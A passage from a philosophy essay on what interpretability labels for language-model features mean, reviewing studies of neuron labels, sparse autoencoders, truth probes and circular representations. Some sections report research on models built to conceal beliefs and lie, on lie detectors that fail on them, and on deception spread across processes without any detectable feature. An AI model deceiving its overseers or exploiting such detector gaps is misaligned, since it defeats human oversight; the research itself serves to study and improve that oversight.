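Wright thinks we can avoid this by distinguishing two notions. "Correct" is the minimalist's notion and applies to any properly assertible statement, while "true" is more demanding and applies only to statements that represent real facts. Someone who denies that there are facts about content can say that statements about truth conditions are at most correct. Step 2 then establishes only that "S is true" is itself at most correct, and step 4 establishes only that "true" is more demanding than "correct". These results conflict only if there must be a real fact about which statements are true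 and which are merely correct. Someone who denies facts about content must reject that assumption anyway, because the difference depends on what the statements mean. The drawback is that their own thesis is then merely correct and doesn't state a fact, which is odd for a thesis about which facts there are, but not contradictory.

Price's simpler answer is to drop the denial. Price agrees with Boghossian that anyone who says the word "refers" fails to refer to anything is using the notion they want to reject. A global expressivist can instead leave reference and truth out of the theory. Knowles (2026) describes the result as deflating questions about what exists, not answering them. In *Scientific vs Subject Naturalism*, Knowles argues that Price's approach eventually becomes incoherent too, and prefers a view that offers no general account of how language relates to reality.

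If Price is right, an expressivist shouldn't say that the bridge feature has no content, or that the label fails to describe one. Anyone persuaded by the evidence can say that the feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and that this is true. The expressive reading is then only the claim that we can explain why people apply and withdraw such labels without supposing that the labels match a content in the feature. This claim could be false, but it doesn't undermine itself.

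Another way out is to adopt the expressive reading only for AI models. English sentences would then have truth conditions in the ordinary way, and Boghossian's argument would not apply. Boghossian and Wright both think that what holds for thoughts must also hold for sentences. Wright's reason is that words have meaning by convention, and conventions depend on people's beliefs and intentions. But this connects human sentences with human thoughts, not with features in a language model. Supporters of the restricted view still have to explain why Ann's thoughts have content as a matter of fact and the model's features don't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about intentions wouldn't be enough, since it is about outputs.

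### Circularity

On the expressive reading, Ann labels the feature as she does because she is disposed to interpret it as standing for Tuesday. Nobody could have that disposition without the concept of Tuesday, so anyone who explains her label this way attributes to her the same concept that she attributes to the feature. If attributions express dispositions, this one expresses a disposition of the person explaining the label, and we can ask the same question about that person.

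The expressive reading is an account of what people do when they attribute concepts, and an account of a practice can use that practice. Linguists, for example, use words to explain how people use the word "word". An account of what it takes to have a concept would fail if it were circular in this way. There is also no harmful regress, because Ann can interpret the feature without first interpreting herself.

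This reply leaves part of the difficulty. On Brown's view, an interpreter works out what people believe by asking what they rationally ought to believe. If that makes an attribution of belief a normative judgement, Brown is explaining normative judgements in terms of belief and vice versa. Brown's preferred answer is that this "ought" only describes what rationality involves, without recommending anything. A moral expressivist can then treat it as an ordinary fact that someone believes stealing is wrong. An expressivist about *all* attributions of concepts and beliefs can't do the same, because attributions to the speaker also need explaining.

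Gibbard has a similar problem. Boghossian points out that if statements about content consist only of "oughts", they are really normative judgements. Gibbard explains normative judgements as plans, but plans also have content. Someone who plans to accept "That's a dog" in Pierre's situation has a plan about that sentence and that situation, and on Gibbard's theory, saying what the plan is about is another normative judgement.

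Barker tries to avoid this by describing the states behind our statements only by their causes and effects. We could likewise describe which passages Ann marks as misses, what she bets on and when she changes the label. For an automatic labeller, this description could be complete, since researchers can follow every calculation that leads from a set of excerpts to the output "Tuesday". But it would only explain why the program produced those seven letters. To say that the program attributed the concept of Tuesday, rather than "Tuesday before 2100 and Wednesday from then on", someone has to interpret the letters. Barker accepts this and calls meaning "irreducibly interpretative".

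The expressive reading presupposes interpreters who already have concepts. It can explain what they are doing when they attribute concepts to each other or to a model, but not how anything comes to have a concept. A successful theory of content would explain this, and would apply to both Ann and the feature. I think this is the most serious objection, although it shows only that the expressive reading leaves a question unanswered, not that it is wrong about attributions.

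### Whether scientists mean their attributions literally

Scientists often say how confident a language model is in an answer. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that such statements are generally literal, meaning that they express beliefs that can be true or false and that purport to describe facts about the model's credences, or degrees of confidence.

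Keeling and Street first argue that a scientist who says a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* seems to be describing the model. The scientist backs up the statement with measurements, which would be strange if there were nothing to measure. Keeling and Street then reject two other interpretations. They argue that such statements aren't shorthand for the probability of the next token, because scientists attribute confidence about films and much else, not only about which token comes next. Nor are the statements shorthand for useful probability estimates obtained from a model, because many of these scientists want models to be honest and recognise that a model could give well-calibrated estimates just by imitating a person who does.

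Keeling and Street are much less sure that statements attributing credences to models are true. They think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. A probe that distinguishes true sentences from false ones might be detecting something like a desire that happens to correlate with truth. The usual measurements also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model's confidence. For example, researchers can ask a model the same question many times and count its answers, but the counts depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 75% and "no" 25% at a temperature of 1, "yes" rises to 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 63% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, but say we would still need a reason to think that the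 frequency of an answer reflects the model's confidence in it.

Another method is to read confidence directly from the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" 60%, "sure" 10%, "no" 20% and other words the remaining 10%. Its confidence could be 60%, or 70% if "sure" counts as a yes, or 78% if we also ignore the other words. But some of those words might be "probably" or "unlikely", which also express a degree of confidence. Rewording the question can also change all the numbers.

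This argument's point about measurement carries over quite well to concepts. A sparse autoencoder's features depend on the penalty the researcher chooses, much as how often a model gives an answer depends on the temperature. The distinction between confidence and imitation also has a counterpart, since researchers want to know whether a "deception" feature responds to deception or only to texts that mention it. Any reading of concept attributions must allow for that difference.

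The argument that the statements are literal applies less well to language models. Interpretability researchers sometimes define their terms so that labels are shorthand, as Freiesleben does with "represents". A literal reading is probably easier to defend for "Claude has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" than for the label on a single feature, although even that sentence can be a loose way of describing what Claude can do.

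Keeling and Street also don't consider an expressive reading. Both alternatives they reject replace a statement about confidence with one about probabilities, which an expressivist doesn't do. A global expressivist can agree that the scientists' statements are literal, express beliefs and can be true or false. People who argue about morality also use descriptive grammar, give evidence and try to find out who is right, and moral expressivists don't conclude from this that moral facts explain their behavior. The way scientists talk about models is some reason to take their statements as descriptions, and an expressivist needs an argument for setting that reason aside. But we would expect scientists to talk the same way if they were defending interpretations they took seriously.

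## Whether a concept label says more than a prediction

When Ann labels a feature "Tuesday", she expects certain texts to activate it and expects altering it to have certain effects. On the functional reading, the label amounts only to these expectations.

### An exact version of the functional reading

Let f(x) be a feature's strength on a text x. A label covers some texts and not others. To test it, we need a collection of new texts, which nobody used in choosing the label. The label's activity score is the share of these texts for which

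f(x) > 0 exactly when the label covers x.

A label's effect score is the share of alterations to the feature after which the model's output changes as predicted from the label. Alterations include strengthening the feature, switching it off or giving it the value it has on another text. On the functional reading, a label is correct to the degree that both scores are high, and nothing else could make it right or wrong.

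A label can therefore be more or less correct, and how correct it is depends on the texts and alterations in the test. People also have to agree on what the label predicts, which is often less obvious for alterations than for texts.

These predictions are about the feature, not about how people will interpret it. Most people who read the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly might call it "Tuesday" even if the feature is inactive on most texts about Tuesday.

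### Two labels for one feature

Suppose one researcher labels a feature "cooking" and another labels it "step-by-step instructions". They first test it on 100 recipes and 100 news stories, and later on 100 furniture manuals and 100 restaurant reviews. These invented figures show how the labels would do:

| Texts | Feature active on | "Cooking" correct on | "Step-by-step instructions" correct on |
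|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recipes | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 100 news stories | 4 | 96 | 96 |
| 100 furniture manuals | 85 | 15 | 85 |
| 100 restaurant reviews | 6 | 6 | 94 |

On the recipes and news stories, both labels are correct for 188 of 200 texts, or 94%. On the manuals and reviews, "cooking" is correct for 10.5% and "step-by-step instructions" for 89.5%. The recipes and news stories couldn't separate the labels because every text about cooking was also a set of instructions.

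A larger test doesn't help much if it has the same gap. If only one text in a hundred were a manual or a review, the overall scores would be 93.2% and 94.0%, and the researchers might reasonably ignore the difference. Altering the feature could distinguish the labels sooner. If the researchers strengthen it while the model is describing a day at the beach, they would expect the model to mention food under one label and to write numbered steps under the other.

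### Labels that hold for only some texts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and looked at which sentences most strongly activated each neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from a collection of novels described people taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or bag.

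Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or direction, or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons they examined, 82% of 33 random directions, and 14% of the random sets of sentences. A prediction that people would see a pattern in a neuron's top sentences would usually have been correct, but the same prediction about a random direction would have been correct about as often.

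Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common. Still, for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections, compared with between 23% and 30% of pairs in any one collection.

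This is a problem for the label "songs", but not for the functional reading. On that reading, it is a bad label because it predicts badly outside Quora. Restricting it to questions on Quora might make it correct, but few people would have a use for the restricted label.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a test very close to the exact functional reading. They examined GPT-4's labels for 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own test. For each label, another model wrote sentences containing words or phrases that the label covered. The researchers also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

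On average, neurons were active on 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the phrases that activated their neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, those that scored higher in the original test didn't tend to do better in the new one.

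The original test missed such errors because it used so few texts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The test used five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵) that at least one of the five random excerpts does. The label would nearly always get a perfect score, even though the neuron is not active on "2001".

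The labels did even worse at predicting effects. In one kind of test, researchers set a neuron to the value it takes when the prompt mentions 2000, then have the model complete "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer "2001". Huang and colleagues ran such tests on groups of neurons, using numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Groups chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as random groups, except on numbers. Groups chosen by how well their activity correlated with the relevant words did much better. The researchers found no task in which altering a single neuron had the predicted effect.

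These results concern an old model and an early labelling method, and Cammarata's audits of a newer model were much more encouraging. But Huang and colleagues also point out that labels in ordinary language can be vague, which better tools won't necessarily fix. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether this covers pasta or mozzarella. On the functional reading, a label this vague is more incomplete than false, because nobody can score it until they decide what it predicts. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a programming language instead.

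### Probes for truth

A probe's label can fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to separate true sentences from false ones, using examples like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The probe may learn to detect truth, or only whether the place names often appear together. Either label would fit the probe's outputs on these sentences, but the two imply different outputs for "Paris is not in France", which is false but combines two names that often appear together.

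In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods of using a model's activations to find out what it takes to be true. They concluded that the methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways", including from ordinary sentences to negated ones. A shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, identifies the model as LLaMA 30b. If a probe works only on sentences without the word "not", there is little reason to label what it detects "true", and the functional reading can explain why.

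*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a truth probe handles negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. The paper trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements of the same facts, in models ranging from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. A probe counted as successful if it ranked a true statement above a false one more than half the time, which is a low standard for a truth detector.

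Later work studied lies that models tell rather than sentences that researchers supply, and the problem persists. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes for truth, deception and lying often fail when the model plays a character with false beliefs, and that they often track other features that correlated with lying in their training data. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 models that conceal their beliefs, and used the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A separate AI model that read the written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% across lies and honest answers, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs showed in that reasoning.

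The label "lie" is harder to test than "Tuesday". Anyone can see whether a passage is about Tuesday, but a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so testing that label requires evidence of the model's beliefs. A content theorist might take this to show that prediction isn't enough, but a functionalist can reply that researchers establish beliefs by making more predictions. In this case, the institute's researchers also checked that the concealed beliefs carried over to tasks they hadn't used in training. If that is what having a belief amounts to, applying the label "lie" is still a prediction, though a more complicated one.

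### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

The labels discussed so far failed because they predicted badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, present a harder case, in which labels predict well but the network has learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the parameters with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the random networks, and had another model label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, that model read excerpts with certain words marked and judged whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

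For the larger networks, labels scored about as well on the random versions as on the trained ones, but close to chance on a control in which each word got a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the good scores came from information about which word the network received. Even a random network's activations carry this information, because the network turns the same word into the same vector each time.

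One feature from an untrained network was active on the word "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and sports shoes. The label "the word 'trainers'" describes this activity well, but "sports coaches" doesn't. Heap and colleagues measured how word-specific features are by calculating the entropy of their activity, which is 0 bits if all of it falls on one word and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features were active on many words but still had accurate labels. Features of untrained networks tended to be active on only one word or a few.

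A random network surely doesn't have the concept of a trainer, yet the label "the word 'trainers'" could get an excellent activity score for one of its features. A functionalist can reply that the label would have a low effect score, because a random network outputs gibberish and strengthening the feature won't make it write about trainers. The label then correctly describes when the feature is active, but that isn't enough to attribute a concept. This is a good reply, but it means that an automatic score based only on activity tests half of what a functionalist needs.

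The effects of altering features don't on their own show which features belong to a trained model, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the feature directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point throughout training. In others, the directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active stayed fixed. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on how well labels predicted when features were active, and 0.73 against 0.72 on whether altering features changed specific facts in the model's output.

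Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time, to check whether autoencoders found the right ones. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore describe activations quite well without finding the parts that produced them. Labels for its features may still be correct if "correct" means "predicts well", but that standard won't satisfy someone who expects labels to name the model's own parts.

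### Different features from the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that the parts can differ even when researchers use the same method. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features had a close match, compared with 42% in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

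Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder pointed in a very different direction and had a vague label that scored 0.56. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder would have missed the country-name feature.

More recent work makes this look less arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear when someone trains a new autoencoder. The features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Yet groups of these less stable features often occupy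 the same small region of activation space across autoencoders, though each autoencoder divides that region differently.

Both grids can support accurate predictions, so the functional reading is still tenable, but the idea that a model has one true list of features to label is harder to defend. Paulo and Belrose, citing the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, note that hoping to list all the features in a model seems to presuppose a single objective way of dividing it up. They think we should treat an autoencoder's features as a useful division rather than as the features the model really uses.

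### When any network fits any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic problem for predictions about effects. It examines causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher matches a variable in the algorithm with some part of the network's activity, then runs the network on one input while giving that part the value it has on another input. If the match is right, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output would if the variable were changed in the same way.

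To do this, the researcher needs a map from activations to variables. Most use a linear map, which finds variables along directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for a task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
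3. In every layer, some pattern of activations can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so a complicated enough map can look up the input and choose new activations that lead to the desired output. The algorithm is then as much a feature of the map as of the network.

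Sutter and colleagues found that they could learn such maps in practice, even without the fifth assumption. In one task, the model has to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names. With complicated maps, the researchers got 100% of the predicted changes even in networks with random connection strengths, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to that only after the network had learned the task through training.

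This threatens the functional reading more than any poor label does. If researchers may alter the network in any way they choose, they can make almost any label predict the effects, so a high effect score can be worthless. The functionalist therefore has to restrict the alterations in advance. This is fairly natural for a feature, which is a fixed direction that researchers can strengthen or weaken without designing a new map. But that assumes directions are the right things to alter, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

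Testing on new cases also helps. The complicated maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. The functional reading already requires new texts, and this result shows that they should differ from the old ones in relevant ways, such as the names they use.

### What prediction might leave out

The experiments are compatible with the functional reading as long as researchers test labels on varied texts and with restricted alterations. Someone could still object that a label means more than such tests can measure, and in particular that it seems to allow for mistakes by the feature itself. In the invented example, the feature was active on six restaurant reviews. If it represents instructions, it was wrong about those reviews, whereas on the functional reading they seem to be only exceptions to the label.

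The functionalist can distinguish harmful exceptions from useful ones. Suppose researchers switch the feature off on those six reviews. If the model gets better at predicting what comes next, the activity was harmful, and we can call it a mistake in a practical sense. If the model gets worse, the activity was useful, and the researchers should look for a broader label. This test captures much of what people want from the idea of error, but it needs a standard for how well the model is doing. It also brings the functional reading close to theories that base content on function, although it considers what the activity does now, while they consider why training kept it. Those theories can also count an activation as a mistake even when it does no harm.

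Another objection is that we need to explain why a label keeps working on new kinds of text. A content theorist can say that it works because the feature represents instructions. The functionalist will answer that this explains little until we know how the network recognises instructions, and that an account of that mechanism would explain the label's success without mentioning content.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask that an explanation match a model's internal steps as well as its outputs. They call this explanatory faithfulness and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. For example, two programs might sort a list correctly by different methods, but only one would explain how a given computer sorts it.

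This is a good reason not to judge labels only by the model's outputs. But on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, an explanation matches the model's internal steps to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer are close to the real ones. A functionalist can accept this as a demand for predictions about more of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go beyond the functional reading when they argue that each model has a single ideal explanation for researchers to find. The results on different autoencoders don't refute this, since two lists of features could be partial descriptions of one mechanism, but they show how hard it would be for researchers to know that they had found the ideal explanation.

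The objection about ties is the hardest to answer because it assumes that the predictions are already as good as they can be. The labels "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" might predict exactly the same activity and effects in a language model, even though the first relates the feature to a bridge and the second only to writing. This is a version of the disjunction problem, and more tests of the same kind will not solve it.

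The functionalist answers that the two labels make the same predictions only if no experiment can separate them, and that neither is then more correct than the other. We can choose whichever is shorter or easier to use. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what the feature does, but it implies that the accidental copy of Claude, whose connection strengths came from a random number generator, deserves exactly the same labels as the original. Someone who thinks that only the trained model's feature is about the bridge must therefore mean more by the label than a prediction about how the network behaves.

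### Abilities without a feature

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questions how much even accurate labels can tell us, arguing that a model may do something without any feature that stands for it. Smith draws on Dennett's distinction between explicit representations, such as a number in a spreadsheet cell, and tacit ones, where a system simply behaves as if it knew something.

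Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep found a better expected result for the first. Part of the program may record which move it chose, but perhaps no part records why that move is better. The reason lies in the search as a whole. Some knowledge probably has to work without an explicit record. If a program could apply a rule about how knights move only by consulting an explicit copy of the rule, it would need another rule for applying that copy, and so on. At some point, it must make the right moves without consulting a rule.

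A system may also act toward a goal without representing it. Bacteria behave in ways that help them leave many descendants, but nothing inside them needs to stand for that goal. Smith worries about plans to make AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. A model could deceive people through many processes working together, with no feature that anyone would label "deception".

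This counts against inferring that a model lacks a concept from the fact that nobody has found a feature for it, but not against the functional reading of a single label, which only makes predictions about that label's feature. A functionalist who says that a model has the concept of deception should be predicting what the whole model will do. Even a complete list of accurate labels might not be enough to predict that, just as we couldn't predict AlphaZero's next move from a correct description of every part unless we also ran the search.

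## Internal features that human concepts fit badly

When a label predicts a feature's activity badly, researchers can often find a better one, as in the invented case where "step-by-step instructions" replaced "cooking". Some features are harder to label because no everyday word fits them, even when researchers know exactly what they do. A model may store something familiar, such as a day of the week, in an unfamiliar format. It may have a concept that people lack but could learn. Or nobody may have found any wording for a state. Only the last case gives reason to doubt that concepts are the right tool for describing the state.

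### Addition by turning around circles

In modular addition, numbers return to 0 when they reach a fixed limit, as the days of the week do. If Sunday is day 0, four days after Friday (day 5) is Tuesday (day 2), because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to do such sums with a limit of 113. They trained their main network on only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it did well only on those, but after about 10,000 rounds of training it also got nearly all the others right. They then worked out the network's method from its connection strengths.

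The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. With a limit of 7, each step is 360°/7, or about 51.43°, so 5 has the angle A = 257.14° and 4 has the angle B = 205.71°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle:

cos A = −0.2225, sin A = −0.9749

cos B = −0.9010, sin B = −0.4339

Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates for the sum:

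cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.2005 − 0.4230 = −0.2225

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.8784 + 0.0965 = 0.9749

This is the point at 102.86°, the angle for 2. The network never has to subtract 7, because the total of 462.86° is a full turn plus 102.86° and so ends at the same point.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between its point and this one. It also does the same calculation on other circles, where each step is a different size, and adds up the scores. These are the scores for 5 + 4 with one circle, and with a second circle whose steps are twice as large:

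| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two circles | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second circle widens the gap in score between the right answer and the best wrong ones. This matters more with a limit of 113, where the best wrong answer on any single circle would score 0.998. The main network used five circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed them, its performance fell to chance, whereas removing everything at the other frequencies improved it slightly.

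On one of the five circles, each step is 14 × 360°/113. The cosine for this circle is high for 0, 8 and 16, so someone who read a few top examples might label it "multiples of 8". But the cosine is 0.998 for 105, which isn't a multiple of 8, and only 0.75 for 104, which is. The formula describes this direction correctly for every number, although no everyday word does.

Other networks use similar methods, though not always the same circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits and different numbers of frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that does modular addition with images.

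### Days of the week

GPT-2 and Mistral 7B also represent the days of the week as a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. One group in each model forms a circle with the seven days in order. They treat the circle as a single two-dimensional feature because it doesn't split into independent parts. One coordinate of a point on the circle restricts what the other can be. Labelling parts of the circle "Monday" and "Tuesday" is accurate but leaves out how the days are related.

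They also asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, moving the day in the question to a different point on the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations for that word. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 correctly, so having the circle isn't enough for a model to answer these questions reliably.

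Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds days to a weekday by ordinary addition, rather than by moving around the weekday circle, as one might expect. Similarly, to work out what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does use circles for the addition, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers rather than every 12, which suits decimal arithmetic. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

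To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's activations from questions about months into plain sums. In over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, the model then gave the sum they had predicted, such as 14 for six months after August. It never answered with a month. The best label for the copied state is therefore "fourteen", an ordinary concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. This result is compatible with the earlier experiment, which changed the day named in the question, because the circle can carry information about the day even if the model does the addition later by other means.

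A circle also has points between the days, and it isn't obvious what they stand for. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activation towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" shifts it towards Wednesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) also found such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of a similar size.

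They then had the model predict what hour a train would leave on a given day. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a separate direction, which distinguishes early from late, changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If they are right, labelling the midpoint "midnight on Tuesday" would describe a curve that researchers drew through the data, not a state the model uses to tell the time. The names of the seven days would then fit the model's states better than the smooth circle suggested.

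### Counting characters along a curve

Emails, court rulings and computer code often have a fixed maximum line width. A person can see how much room is left on a line, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, which doesn't show how long each one is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in the right places.

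In one example, the maximum line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, so the model writes "tin". If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model starts a new line.

The team found ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths narrow down the count. When the team averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. The curve is a compromise, since 150 separate directions would take up too much space and a straight line would make the counts hard to tell apart.

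The model has a similar curve for the width of the line. Some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, rotate one curve to line up with the other when the count and the width differ by a certain amount. Several heads, each set to a different amount, together estimate how much room is left. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. When the team replaced the part of the activations that encodes the count with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

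"The number of characters since the last line break" describes this curve well and is easy to understand, though it is longer than a typical label. Labelling the ten features separately would be accurate but would hide the curve they belong to. A linear probe can also mislead here, because it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count even though the model doesn't store the count along a straight line.

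Gurnee and colleagues also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting. The resulting errors are closer to natural mistakes than the altered boards in the Othello experiments, because the illusions change only the text the model reads. If the state represents the count, that representation can be wrong.

The team warns that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is straightforward mainly for quantities they already know about. Finding the right curve is much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

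### A feature that skips the word "short"

Sometimes an ordinary concept fits the language model but not the features an autoencoder finds in it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature from the language model Gemma 2 2B that seems to stand for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are on S words with the share of S words that activate it, was 0.81 out of 1. But it wasn't active on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A different feature, for "short" in its various spellings, was active instead.

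The cause is the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model's activation on "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a strength, and therefore a penalty, of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes some of "starts with S", and the "starts with S" feature then has to stay inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

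They confirmed the explanation with artificial data whose true features they knew. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", absorption appeared.

In Gemma, switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the part of that feature that points towards "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so that part was responsible. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds made by others. Autoencoders with more features, or trained more strongly towards sparsity, had more of it, and they doubt that changing these settings could remove it.

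A linear probe trained on the language model's activations recognised first letters better than the best feature from any of the autoencoders. "Starts with S" therefore describes something in the model, but the autoencoder's feature misses some S words. Listing the exceptions could make the label accurate, though people would have to find them first. Missing a few S words does little harm, but a feature labelled "deception" could fail to activate on one kind of deception for the same reason, so its inactivity would be weak evidence that a model is honest.

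### Chess concepts that people can learn

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) still found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts, so training without human examples doesn't necessarily make a network's concepts alien to people.

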